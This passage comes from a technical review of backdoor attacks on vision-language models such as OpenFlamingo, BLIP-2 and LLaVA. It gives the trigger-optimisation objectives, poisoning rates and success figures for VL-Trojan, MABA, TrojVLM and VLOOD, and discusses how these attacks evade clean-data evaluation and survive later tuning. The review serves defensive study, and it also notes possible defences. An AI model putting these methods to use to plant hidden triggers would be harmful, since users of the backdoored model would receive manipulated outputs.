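$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(v(\hat I_i),\, v(I_i)\big) + \cos\big(v(\hat I_i),\, u(y_i)\big)\Big]$$

Minimizing $\mathcal{L}_1$ makes each triggered image's embedding dissimilar to that of its clean version. The second cosine compares the triggered embedding with $u(y_i)$, the CLIP text encoder's embedding of the clean image's text label. CLIP learned to give matching images and texts similar embeddings, so this term removes some of the picture's original meaning from the triggered embedding. The attack uses CLIP's text encoder only to make the patch, and OpenFlamingo doesn't use it at all.

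The second part draws the triggered embeddings together. It takes the triggered images in a shuffled batch and rewards similarity between neighbours:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\cos\big(v(\hat I_i),\, v(\hat I_{i+1})\big)$$

The full objective is $\alpha\mathcal{L}_1 + \beta\mathcal{L}_2$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two terms. The idea for $\mathcal{L}_2$ came from earlier research in which triggered images clustered on their own when the encoder was trainable. The optimised patch is meant to produce the same clustering with a frozen encoder.

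All this happens before the victim tunes the model. It resembles the search for an adversarial image, except that the target is an unusual embedding rather than a particular answer. The connector learns the answer from the poisoned responses, through the ordinary tuning loss. Liang and colleagues optimised the patch only on the images they meant to poison, which reduced the computation needed.

### Why they added text

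A patch designed for one encoder may have little effect on another. Liang and colleagues therefore added a second trigger, a short string of characters in the instruction, which reaches the language model without passing through the vision encoder. They chose it to make an instruction's embedding as different as possible from that of the original. If $x_i$ is the original instruction, $\hat x_i$ the instruction with the string added, and $e$ a text encoder, the quantity to minimise is

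$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(e(\hat x_i),\, e(x_i)\big).$$

This addresses the same conflict through the instruction. The connector's cross-attention layers combine image vectors with text, so a change in the instruction can change their output even when the image embeddings are nearly identical.

The instructions are short questions, so Liang and colleagues limited the string's length to make it less noticeable. But the formula rewards only difference, not natural wording, so someone reading the dataset would probably notice this trigger sooner than the plausible replacement instructions Xu and colleagues had used in text-only models.

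### The main results

Liang and colleagues tuned the 3-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo on an image-description dataset of about 23,000 examples. They poisoned 116 of them, or 0.5%, and changed the responses to say the picture showed a banana. They then tested the model on two other photo collections, COCO and Flickr30K. They counted the attack as successful when the model's caption for a triggered image wrongly mentioned a banana.

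For comparison, they ran five older attacks that had been developed for image classifiers.

| Attack | Type of image trigger | CIDEr on clean COCO images | Success on COCO | Success on Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 87.2 | – | – |
| BadNet | plain patch | 88.0 | 37.3% | 52.8% |
| Blended | faint second image over the whole picture | 88.5 | 30.7% | 24.5% |
| ISSBA | invisible pattern, different for each picture | 89.9 | 10.4% | 12.1% |
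| FTrojan | change to the picture's frequencies | 89.8 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| SIG | wave pattern | 86.1 | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| VL-Trojan | optimised patch, plus text | 87.2 | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Only VL-Trojan has a text trigger, but the optimised patch alone accounts for the difference, since it reached 99.9% on COCO without any text.

Performance on clean images did not reveal the attack. The model with the VL-Trojan backdoor scored 87.19 on COCO, compared with 87.17 for the model tuned on unaltered data. Four of the five models with other backdoors scored higher than the unattacked model, which suggests that differences of two or three points are mostly chance.

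VL-Trojan still succeeded more than 80% of the time with only 23 poisoned examples (a rate of 0.1%), while the older attacks had almost no effect. This matters for datasets built from many contributors, where an attacker may control only a few examples.

In another experiment, the backdoor carried over to captioning, a task that the tuning data did not contain. The model was learning to describe the differences between two pictures. The attacker put the patch in one picture of a pair and supplied a response saying that only that picture showed a banana. At a poisoning rate of 0.16%, the tuned model mentioned a banana in 99.98% of its captions for triggered COCO images, compared with 26.8% for the plain patch. The connector had evidently linked the unusual embedding to the object, and not just to one form of question.

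### Separation, clustering and text on their own

To find out which part of the method matters, Liang and colleagues halved the poisoning rate to 0.25%, or about 58 examples, and tested the parts separately.

| Trigger | Success on COCO | Success on Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Patch optimised for separation only ($\mathcal{L}_1$) | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Patch optimised for clustering only ($\mathcal{L}_2$) | 16.6% | 21.1% |
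| Patch optimised for both | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Text trigger only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Patch optimised for both, plus text | 97.9% | 98.5% |

Most of the gain comes from separating the triggered embeddings from the clean ones, as the linear case predicts. Clustering the triggered embeddings helps little if they sit among the clean ones, because the connector would still need to produce different outputs for nearly the same input. Once they lie far from the clean ones, clustering them adds another 8 or 9 points, because the connector then has to map only one small region of the embedding space to the same response, instead of many scattered points.

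The plain patch's success rate on COCO rose from 0.7% with about 58 poisoned examples to 37.3% with 116. More examples would not have helped if the encoder had erased the patch completely, so the difference between the embeddings must be small but usable with enough poisoned data.

A developer who has the dataset can also use this separation and clustering to look for poisoned images, by passing every image through the same frozen encoder and searching for a group whose embeddings are close to each other but far from the rest. Liang and colleagues suggested this, along with adding noise to the images before encoding them, but tested neither. The search would be less useful against a plain patch, because the embeddings of patched images overlap with those of clean ones, although an attack with a plain patch also needs more poisoned examples.

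### When the attacker has the wrong encoder

To test an attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder, Liang and colleagues used three other members of the CLIP family as surrogates. Two were vision transformers, like the victim's encoder but of different sizes, and the third was a convolutional network. They again used 116 poisoned examples, and they made the text trigger on surrogate models too.

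| Encoder used to make the patch | Success with image trigger only | Success with image and text |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own (ViT-L/14) | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Smaller vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 1.1% | 97.7% |
| Larger vision transformer (ViT-H/14) | 0.7% | 99.6% |
| Convolutional network (RN50) | 64.6% | 99.8% |

The image trigger failed almost completely on the two transformers. This fits the account of separation, since an image that is unusual for one encoder may be ordinary for another. Liang and colleagues plotted the victim model's embeddings and found that images with patches made using a surrogate model were not effectively separated from clean images.

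The convolutional network was the best surrogate, although its design differs most from the victim's. The patches made on the transformers did far worse than the plain patch, which had reached 37.3% with the same number of examples, so a patch optimised for the wrong encoder can be worse than one that is not optimised at all. Both results are harder to explain, and three surrogates are too few to establish what makes a patch transfer.

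Adding text raised success to at least 97.7% in every case. The text trigger was probably responsible for most of the effect, since two of the patches were almost useless on their own. But at a poisoning rate of 0.25%, text alone had succeeded only 1.0% of the time. Either the text trigger becomes effective somewhere between 58 and 116 poisoned examples, or it works only when combined with a patch, even one that can't produce the output alone. Liang and colleagues favour the first explanation, writing that the text trigger depends on a relatively high poisoning rate. Testing text alone at 0.5% would settle the question, but they report text-only results only at 0.25%. *BackdoorVLM* later tested two open models and found that the text half of a bimodal trigger usually overwhelms the image half, which makes the first explanation more likely.

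A victim who keeps the choice of encoder secret gains limited protection. Secrecy can defeat an optimised patch, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can also alter the instructions. An attacker could also guess the encoder. LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses a version of the same ViT-L/14 design as OpenFlamingo, though *VL-Trojan* does not test whether a patch made for one version works on the other.

### Larger models and clean examples in the prompt

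VL-Trojan had a high success rate on all the OpenFlamingo versions, which have about 3, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The older attacks mostly worked better on the 9-billion-parameter version than on the 3-billion one, whose language model is from the same family. However, the plain patch worked better on the 4-billion-parameter version, which has a different language model, than on the 9-billion one.

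All three versions share one vision encoder, so a given patch changes the image embedding by the same amount in each. The differences must come from the connector and the language model. Larger language models may be better at using small differences in their input. The connector may also matter, since its cross-attention layers have to match the language model in width and number. A larger language model therefore needs a larger connector, which has more parameters in which to store a backdoor. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

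Flamingo-type models can also take a few captioned example images before the image they have to describe. Liang and colleagues placed up to four clean examples before each triggered image. The older attacks succeeded less often as the number of examples rose, while VL-Trojan's success rate stayed high.

They argue that clean examples make the model rely more on the picture's content, which weakens the older triggers because a picture with a plain patch keeps nearly its normal embedding and the model can describe it as usual. An optimised patch replaces much of that content, leaving less for the model to describe. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that VL-Trojan's link was stronger to begin with and four examples were too few to weaken it. Clean demonstrations had also helped somewhat against poisoned text-only models.

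### How serious the obstacle is

Later results suggest that plain triggers work better than the first version of *VL-Trojan* implied. In the revised version, published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the attack's lead over its competitors is 15.68 points, down from 62.52 in the preprint. If VL-Trojan still succeeded nearly every time, the best competing attack must have succeeded about 84% of the time. The revised version also claims robustness across model architectures, while the preprint claimed it only across model sizes.

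Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested a plain patch on models with other connectors. They trained only the connector, keeping the encoder and language model frozen as in OpenFlamingo. The patch succeeded 99.4% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 99.3% on Qwen3-VL. These rates are higher than the 37.3% from *VL-Trojan*, but they can't be compared directly because Liu and Zhang's attacker controlled the training as well as the data.

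*ProjLens* (2026) comes closer to the data-level case because its backdoors use the ordinary tuning loss. When only LLaVA-1.5's connector was trained, a plain colour patch succeeded 98.3% of the time and an icon at random positions 97.0%. The experiments used one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, nearly 20 times the poisoning rate in *VL-Trojan*. The higher rate may be enough to explain the difference in results, given how much the plain patch's success rate rose on OpenFlamingo when the poisoning rate doubled.

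The type of connector could matter too. LLaVA's projector converts each vector in the encoder's grid separately, so a patch that covers a few grid squares can change the vectors for those squares a lot even if the average over the whole image barely changes. OpenFlamingo's resampler condenses the grid to a small fixed number of vectors and may lose part of that signal. No published experiment compares the two connectors with the same trigger and poisoning rate.

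Some plain triggers failed in *ProjLens*. When the backdoor was meant to make the model refuse to answer, a small patch worked only 1.5% of the time and a small area of noise 7.7%. To see why, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish triggered images from clean ones using the connector's output. It scored 19 out of 100 for the small patch and 56 for the small area of noise, but between 71 and 98 for the four backdoors that worked.

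This supports the view that a backdoor needs separable embeddings, but the classifier used the connector's output after poisoned tuning, so poor separation could be either a cause or a result of a backdoor's failure. Better separation also did not mean more success among the backdoors that worked. The one with a score of 98 succeeded 82.0% of the time, and the one with a score of 71 succeeded 97.0%.

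### Where the connector stores the backdoor

*ProjLens* found no neurons in the connector that respond only to the trigger, though one might expect a backdoor in such a small part of the model to occupy a few. In the backdoor that produced refusals, the connector's neurons responded about as strongly and as often to triggered images as to clean ones.

The backdoor was nevertheless concentrated in another sense. A change to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple components, ordered by size:

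$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \cdots$$

Each $\sigma_k$ is the size of a component, and the vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ are its output and input directions. The change was spread over many components, but for the refusal backdoor, adding only the three largest from each of the connector's two layers to a clean connector recreated the backdoor with a success rate of 75.4%. Removing a few of the largest components from a backdoored connector often restored much of its normal behaviour, although this worked poorly for the colour patch.

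The researchers also compared the connector's output before and after tuning. Poisoned tuning had shifted the vectors of clean and triggered images in almost the same direction, and for the refusal backdoor this direction corresponded to words from the refusal sentence. The size of a vector's shift correlated with its length when it left the encoder, at above 0.95. *ProjLens* therefore proposes that the trigger works by altering the lengths of some image vectors, which changes how far the connector moves them towards the attacker's response.

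This could help explain why plain patches sometimes work when their embeddings seem to overlap with clean ones. The objective in *VL-Trojan* uses cosines, which measure a vector's direction and ignore its length. A patch that lengthens an embedding but hardly changes its direction would look harmless by that measure, but the connector could still use the extra length. A correlation can't confirm this, however. A direct test would change the lengths without adding a trigger.

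Because the direction is shared, the backdoor is also partly active on clean images. After poisoned tuning, a normalised measure of how likely the model was to refuse clean images rose from 13.3% to 50.9%, though it still answered them normally. In the linear case, this corresponds to clean images moving towards the threshold without crossing it.

### One model family and one object

The experiments in the *VL-Trojan* preprint cover a narrow range of conditions. All the models come from the OpenFlamingo family and share one vision encoder. All the tests measure captioning, even when the tuning data was for another task. The attacker's target output is nearly always the word "banana". This is an easy target, because the model only has to produce one common word and the rest of the caption can be anything.

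Liang and colleagues tested other targets only at the 0.1% poisoning rate. Success varied with the object they chose and tended to fall as the target grew from one word to several. Their results leave it unclear whether so few examples could plant a longer message, such as an advertisement or a refusal.

Later studies covered more models and outputs. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) includes BLIP-2 and Otter, an instruction-tuned relative of OpenFlamingo, and examines what happens when the victim's data differ from the attacker's. In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues point out that earlier attacks, including those with optimised patches, tie a trigger to a single output. Their attack plants several triggers in one model, each with its own output, and they compare it with VL-Trojan on four targets.

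## Mid-2024 to 2025: backdoors under a change of data

*VL-Trojan* tuned and tested its models on everyday photographs. A real attacker may have to use whatever pictures and questions they can collect or generate, and these may be quite different from what users later give the model. A trigger that works on the attacker's pictures might then fail on the user's. From mid-2024, researchers tested this both for attackers who can only alter data and for attackers who train the connector themselves.

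### Ten attacks on restyled data

In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *VL-Trojan*, ran ten established attacks on OpenFlamingo. Five use an image trigger, four a text trigger and one a bimodal trigger.

They made six altered versions of a captioning dataset. An image generator repainted the photographs in an Expressionist or a Realist style, and a language model shortened or expanded either the questions or the answers. For most of the tests, they poisoned 5% of an altered dataset, tuned the model on it, and then tried the trigger on ordinary photographs from COCO and Flickr30K, so only the attacker's data were unusual.

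To measure how far each version had moved from the original, the researchers computed the CLIP similarity between every image and its text, then compared the distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap. It was about 0.60 for both sets of repainted images, 0.39 for the altered questions and at most 0.28 for the altered answers.

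With the original data, every image-trigger attack succeeded more than 76% of the time at a 10% poisoning rate. After training on images repainted in an Expressionist style, a small patch succeeded on 7.7% of COCO test images, while a faint pattern blended over the whole picture succeeded on 99.2%. The two models were about equally good at captioning clean photographs, with CIDEr scores of 83.0 and 83.3, so weaker learning does not explain the patch's low success rate.

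| Attack | Trigger | Success on COCO after Expressionist training | Success on COCO after Realist training | Mean ASR-G (Expressionist / Realist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | small patch | 7.7% | 14.3% | 0.11 / 0.18 |
| Blended | faint pattern over the whole picture | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| LowFrequency | change to the picture's low frequencies | 51.5% | 1.0% | 0.73 / 0.01 |
| WaNet | slight warping | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.01 / 0.01 |
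| InputAware | pattern generated for each picture | 32.7% | 7.5% | 0.39 / 0.16 |
| DualKey | optimised patch plus words | 97.4% | 39.9% | 1.00 / 0.54 |

Liang and colleagues attribute the greater damage from Realist training to a larger mismatch with the original data. Their measurements don't support this, since the two image sets scored nearly the same (0.604 and 0.597). The patch also did slightly better after Realist training.

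### The generalisation score

The last column gives ASR-G, a score that Liang and colleagues introduced to measure how much of an attack's success survives a change of data. Both the preprint by Liang and colleagues and the conference version print it as

$$\text{ASR-G} = \min\left[1 + \frac{A_k - A_t}{\max(A_k, A_t)},\; 1\right],$$

where $A_k$ is the success rate on the attacker's data and $A_t$ the rate on the user's. The sign in the numerator must be a mistake. If an attack falls from 54% to 7.5%, this formula gives 1.86, which the cap reduces to 1, a perfect score for an attack that has mostly stopped working.

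Swapping the two rates in the numerator gives a formula that fits the published results and simplifies to a ratio:

$$\text{ASR-G} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{A_{\text{shifted}}}{A_{\text{original}}}\right)$$

$A_{\text{shifted}}$ is the success rate after training on altered data, and $A_{\text{original}}$ is the rate on the same test images after training on the original data. As a check, InputAware's success rates of 32.7% and 7.5% on COCO correspond to scores of 0.61 and 0.14, and both imply an original rate of about 54%.

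ASR-G is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well an attack worked to begin with and is useful only alongside the success rate itself. One text attack, which rewrites the question in a different literary style, succeeded on only 23.5% of Flickr30K images after training on shortened questions. Its ASR-G was still 0.93, because the attack had been almost as weak on the original data.

### Why the patch failed and the pattern did not

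Liang and colleagues conclude from these results that a trigger carries over better if it is distinctive and does not depend on a particular model or kind of data. WaNet and LowFrequency compute their changes from the picture, so a trigger learned on paintings looks different on photographs. The text triggers also fit this account, since those made of rare characters worked almost as well when the questions changed.

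The small patch is a problem for this explanation because it failed even though it depends on neither the model nor the picture. Saying the patch was not distinctive enough is somewhat circular unless distinctiveness can be measured before the attack.

They also conclude that the trigger competes with the picture's real content. Suppose the model gives the attacker's response when a score is positive, and both the trigger and the content affect that score. In a model trained on paintings, the patch might add 6 and the content of a typical painting might subtract 3, leaving 3. The model may recognise the content of a photograph more clearly, so that the content subtracts 8. This leaves −2, and the model writes a normal caption. A pattern over the whole picture adds more to the score and also obscures the content, so the score can stay positive for both paintings and photographs.

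Attribution maps, which estimate which parts of an image a model's answer depends on, are consistent with this account. In the study's *Supplementary Material*, the model trained on Expressionist images reacts to the patch in other Expressionist images but not in ordinary photographs, where the patch still draws some attention but the rest of the image draws more.

The other evidence for competition is weaker. Changing the answers usually made the attacks more successful, and Liang and colleagues tried to explain this through changes in CLIP's image–text similarity. For three attacks that improved, similarity had fallen more for clean examples than for poisoned ones. The reverse was true for the literary-style attack, which failed. But these differences are summed over roughly 20,000 examples and average less than 0.015 per example. InputAware, one of the three, improved with shortened answers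 only on COCO. On Flickr30K its success rate fell to 26.1%, about half the original rate.

In a further experiment, the patch failed only when the training set contained little or no original data. When original data made up 2% of an otherwise Expressionist training set, the patch's success rate on COCO rose from 7.7% to 87.6%. With Realist images, 2% raised it from 14.3% to 44.5%, and 10% raised it to 86.0%. A few ordinary photographs may be enough for the model to learn to respond to the patch whatever the style of the picture.

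This makes the patch more dangerous in a data-level attack than the 7.7% suggests, because the attacker adds examples to someone else's dataset, which will usually contain plenty of photographs like those users supply. The result does not extend to every trigger. WaNet succeeded only 3.4% of the time even when a tenth of the training set was original data.

DualKey's results suggest that some of these figures vary a lot from run to run. As the share of Realist images rose from 80% to 90%, 98% and 100%, its success rate on COCO went from 91.2% to 60.0%, 1.2% and 39.9%. Neither of the two explanations predicts these changes. The result for the blended pattern is much more reliable, because its success rate on COCO stayed above 97% at every mixture of both styles. Its success rate was also at least 95% when the test images had noise, motion blur, altered brightness or artificial snow. Wang and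 colleagues later found it similarly reliable in other models, with success rates on COCO of 99.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and 95.6% for MiniGPT-v2.

### MABA

Liang and colleagues used both conclusions to design MABA (multimodal attribution backdoor attack). Its image trigger is a simple, conspicuous pattern that doesn't depend on the model or the image. The attacker places it over the parts of the image that matter most for the correct answer, to help it compete with the content.

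An attribution method finds those parts. It divides the picture into regions and selects a set $m^c$ that best supports the correct answer and a set $m^p$ that best supports the attacker's answer. The trigger then covers

$$m = m^c - (m^c \cap m^p),$$

which is everything that supports the correct answer except regions that also help the attacker. If the attacker wants the model to report a banana in a picture of skiers, this would tend to cover the skiers and leave alone anything that resembles a banana. A bimodal version, MABA\*, also marks the most important words in the question.

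MABA did much better than the plain patch when the images changed style. Liang and colleagues report an average ASR-G over three models of 0.318 for the patch and 0.682 for MABA. Those figures don't match the individual scores in the same table, which average 0.27 and 0.61, but the improvement is nearly as large. The improvement came mainly from OpenFlamingo and Otter, where MABA scored between 0.77 and 0.82. On BLIP-2 it scored only 0.21 and 0.26.

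The blended pattern carried over better than MABA, scoring at least 0.98 on all three models. Liang and colleagues argue that MABA's trigger is harder to notice because its position varies and it doesn't cover the whole picture, but they did not test whether people notice it less often.

The headline result, a 97% success rate at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, comes from a larger and more varied tuning set of 350,000 examples, 700 of them poisoned. On COCO, MABA succeeded 95.3% of the time and MABA\* 99.98%, compared with 81.3% for the plain patch and 99.5% for the blended pattern. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, MABA and the plain patch both succeeded 97.5% of the time, so careful placement helps mainly when the attacker controls very few examples. The attacker's choice of object made little difference, with success rates on COCO between 96.3% and 96.8% for five targets, including a chair and a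 bomb. *BackdoorVLM* later tested MABA against other attacks.

All these attacks failed on a version of LLaVA, succeeding at most 3.2% of the time. It had only about 3 million trainable parameters, compared with 1.05 billion in OpenFlamingo. Liang and colleagues suggest limiting the number of trainable parameters as a defence, and think having few of them may also explain BLIP-2's resistance. But the blended pattern worked well on BLIP-2, and LLaVA-1.5's connector alone learned the *ProjLens* backdoors, though at a higher poisoning rate. A small connector may need more poisoned examples, but it doesn't reliably prevent backdoors.

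### TrojVLM: adding words to a correct caption

BLIP-2 is much less resistant when the attacker also controls the training. *TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has all the data, trains the Q-Former and leaves the encoder and language model frozen.

Lyu and colleagues also set a harder goal than making the model name the wrong object. When a picture contains the trigger, the model should insert the attacker's text into an otherwise correct caption. A user who sees an unexpected web address in an accurate description may take the address for an advertisement or a glitch. To check that the rest of the caption was correct, they removed the inserted text and scored what was left in the usual way.

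The ordinary tuning loss sometimes produced nonsense, such as a caption about someone eating a spoon, or repeated the attacker's text. Lyu and colleagues argue that the inserted words disrupt associations that the language model learned in pretraining. They therefore added a semantic-preservation loss, which compares embeddings instead of exact tokens. For a response of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\bar e_i,\, e_i),$$

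averaged over the clean examples and over the poisoned ones. Here $e_i$ is the embedding of the correct token and $\bar e_i$ is the embedding that the model predicts in its place. The attacker minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss.

The two losses treat near misses differently. If the correct word is "dog", the ordinary loss depends only on the probability of "dog", regardless of whether the model prefers "puppy" or "spoon" instead. The cosine is higher for a prediction close to "puppy" than for one close to "spoon", because related words tend to have similar embeddings. The added loss therefore rewards predictions that are close in meaning to the correct word.

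| Task and dataset | Score of the clean model | Score of backdoored models without the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, Flickr8k | 113.5 | 114.7–116.9 | 97.6–98.8% |
| Captions, COCO | 134.7 | 135.8–136.8 | 98.5–99.7% |
| Questions, OK-VQA | 45.0 | 43.4–43.5 | 97.5–98.4% |
| Questions, VQAv2 | 66.1 | 65.5–66.7 | 99.5–99.7% |

The ranges cover inserted text of three types, a word, a sentence and a web address. Caption scores are CIDEr, and question scores measure agreement with human answers. Captions for triggered Flickr8k images were also about as good as normal once the inserted text was removed, scoring between 114.3 and 116.5. On two related models, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, success rates were between 95.6% and 98.6%.

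The semantic-preservation loss contributed little to the attack's success. Removing it lowered the success rate on Flickr8k by at most 1.5 points and the quality of triggered captions by 2.3 to 5.9 CIDEr points. Most of the effect came from ordinary training with many poisoned examples. The lowest poisoning rate tested was 5%, and the main experiments used 10%, which is 20 times the rate in the main *VL-Trojan* experiments.

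In these experiments, the blended pattern also made the captions much worse. It succeeded on every triggered Flickr8k image, but the rest of the caption scored only 4.5, compared with 114.3 for TrojVLM. The pattern presumably hides too much of the picture for the model to describe it. According to the competition account, this is also why the pattern carries over so well between styles. An attacker who wants an accurate caption needs a trigger that leaves the content visible, and such a trigger may be less likely to keep working when the data changes.

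To see how the trigger and the inserted text are linked, Lyu and colleagues set all the image vectors to zero except the 1% that contained the trigger. The model still produced the attacker's text, followed by a generic description of a person. When they set every vector to zero, the model produced only the generic description. The backdoor therefore depends on a small local part of the image representation, and the model can use the rest to write an ordinary caption.

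### VLOOD: training on unrelated examples

TrojVLM assumes the attacker has the original tuning data, but someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the attacker only the model and 3,000 image–text pairs from a different dataset. Its attack, VLOOD, trains the connector on these pairs and a poisoned copy of each.

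Ordinary training on so little unrelated data plants a backdoor but also damages the model. With a plain patch as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of triggered Flickr8k images, while the score on clean images fell from 113.5 to 50.0. A standard evaluation would reveal this drop. In another version, the model inserted the attacker's text into 62.7% of captions for clean images. Half the training captions contained that text, so the model could do fairly well in training by inserting it whether or not the trigger was present.

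VLOOD adds two terms to the loss. The distillation term trains the new model $\tilde F$ to give the same output probabilities as the original model $F$ on clean examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = \text{KL}\big(F(I,x)\,\|\,\tilde F(I,x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the original and new models assign identical probabilities. If the original model gave "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "puppy" 0.2, the new model must match both to bring the divergence to zero, whatever word the unrelated dataset uses. This makes the new model less likely to adopt that dataset's style, so the attacker doesn't need the original data.

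The consistency term applies to poisoned examples and is meant to keep the rest of the caption accurate. It measures the average distance $S$ between predicted and correct token embeddings, adding up the absolute differences in every dimension, and passes the result through a sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-S}}$$

The complete loss balances the clean and poisoned examples with a weight $\lambda$:

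$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}^{\text{clean}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}\big) + \lambda\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}^{\text{poisoned}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}\big)$$

During training, VLOOD adjusts $\lambda$ to give more weight to whichever group the model currently handles worse. Lyu and colleagues tested the parts separately on Flickr8k:

| Added to the ordinary loss | CIDEr on clean images | Attacker's text on clean images | CIDEr on triggered images | Attack success rate |
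|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 111.9 | 62.7% | 111.4 | 99.9% |
| Distillation | 114.0 | 0.0% | 111.6 | 0.0% |
| Consistency | 107.6 | 85.2% | 109.5 | 99.9% |
| Distillation and consistency | 114.1 | 0.0% | 111.6 | 0.0% |
| Changing weights | 104.0 | 0.0% | 109.7 | 99.9% |
| All three | 115.0 | 0.0% | 110.7 | 99.9% |

Distillation alone erased the backdoor completely, although it uses only clean images. The conflict described for *VL-Trojan* can explain this. Triggered and clean images have similar embeddings, so training the model to reproduce its old behaviour on clean images also restores that behaviour on triggered ones. The changing weights prevent this by giving the poisoned examples more influence when the model is failing to learn them.

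The evidence for the consistency term is weaker. Added on its own, it slightly lowered the quality of triggered captions. In the full method, replacing it with more of the ordinary loss reduced CIDEr on clean images from 115.0 to 103.7, but on triggered images only from 110.7 to 108.8. The sigmoid may limit the term's effect. At $S = 10$ the sigmoid's slope is about 0.00005, compared with 0.25 at zero, so the term provides almost no training signal unless the embeddings are already close.

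The complete VLOOD attack succeeded 97.7% to 99.9% of the time on BLIP-2. Caption scores on clean images stayed within about 2 points of the original model's, but question-answering scores fell from 45.0 to 39.4 on OK-VQA and from 66.1 to 60.9 on VQAv2. TrojVLM, which trained on the original data, lost less than 2 points on either benchmark. A user who knew the expected score might notice VLOOD's loss.

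The change of data was also milder than "out-of-distribution" suggests. For captioning, Lyu and colleagues trained on COCO and tested on Flickr8k and Flickr30K, or trained on Flickr8k and tested on COCO. All three consist mainly of everyday photographs with short descriptions, and Liang and colleagues had found that moving between COCO and Flickr30K made little difference even to simple attacks. VLOOD therefore shows that an attacker doesn't need the original dataset, but not that the backdoor would survive a move from photographs to paintings or medical scans. *ReShift* (2026), a newer attack on models that write out their reasoning, was given a harder test. Its in-distribution data were two sets of general and school-science questions, and it also outperformed earlier attacks on MMMU and MathVista, which contain university-level and mathematical problems.

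### What control of training adds, and who has it

An attacker who controls training mainly gains better clean performance and more accurate text around the inserted words. The attack success rate improves little, since ordinary training on enough poisoned examples already brings it near 100%. This attacker also knows which encoder the model uses, and can test the backdoor and try again before releasing anything.

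Lyu's (2025) dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, includes both attacks and calls the risk practical because the attacker does not need direct access to the original training data. The VLOOD attacker does not need that access, but the TrojVLM attacker does, and both still need people to install a model or connector from an untrusted source. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) describes one plausible route for text models, in which the attacker publishes a LoRA adapter as an upgrade to a well-known model and users add it without checking where it came from. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) cites the recent compromise of LiteLLM, a software library for working with language models, as evidence that attackers target trusted AI components. The incident shows that this distribution route is real,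 but it did not involve a backdoored connector.

Restricting the attack to the connector can also help an attacker avoid detection. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, note that the original encoder and language model are public, so a user can compare the weights and find any unauthorised change. A connector tuned for a new task is expected to differ from the original, so a difference there is not evidence of tampering. Yang and colleagues also used TrojVLM and VLOOD on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, which extends the threat beyond the BLIP-2 family and its close relatives.

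Neither *TrojVLM* nor the VLOOD paper tests whether the backdoor survives if the user later tunes the model on their own clean data. Results from other kinds of model vary widely. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the success rate of a backdoor in a text model fell to about 40% after tuning on an unrelated task. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors in models that carry out web and customer-service tasks still worked more than 90% of the time after training on thousands of clean examples.

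Whether a backdoor survives later tuning may depend heavily on where it is placed. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, which control robots, and places the backdoor only in parts that change little during later tuning. On one set of simulated tasks, the attack still succeeded 95.3% of the time after tuning on clean data, compared with 31.7% for an earlier attack. A backdoor may also persist in the connector, even though users retrain that part most often. When Yang and colleagues continued to train backdoored connectors on clean data, the weight directions that they identified with the backdoor kept at least 93% of their strength, measured by squared size.

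## 2025 to 2026: when the frozen component is already compromised

The attackers described so far began with clean pretrained components and planted the backdoor during tuning. A frozen encoder hindered them because tuning could not make it respond to the trigger. But freezing a component also preserves any backdoor that someone planted in it before the developer downloaded it.

Freezing is still common enough for this to matter. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which presents a new way to train vision encoders, describes the frozen front end of a vision-language model as one of their main uses. In its question-answering tests, the encoder and the language model stay frozen and only a small connector is trained, so differences in accuracy reflect the quality of the encoder. Faults in the encoder carry through too, because training only the connector on clean data does not correct the vectors that a compromised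 encoder produces.

### One image with the embedding of another

In the BadVision backdoor attack, the attacker retrains a public vision encoder and publishes the altered copy. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, assume the attacker knows nothing about the connector, language model or task that a developer will later use with the encoder. The attacker needs a few thousand ordinary photographs, but no captions or instructions.

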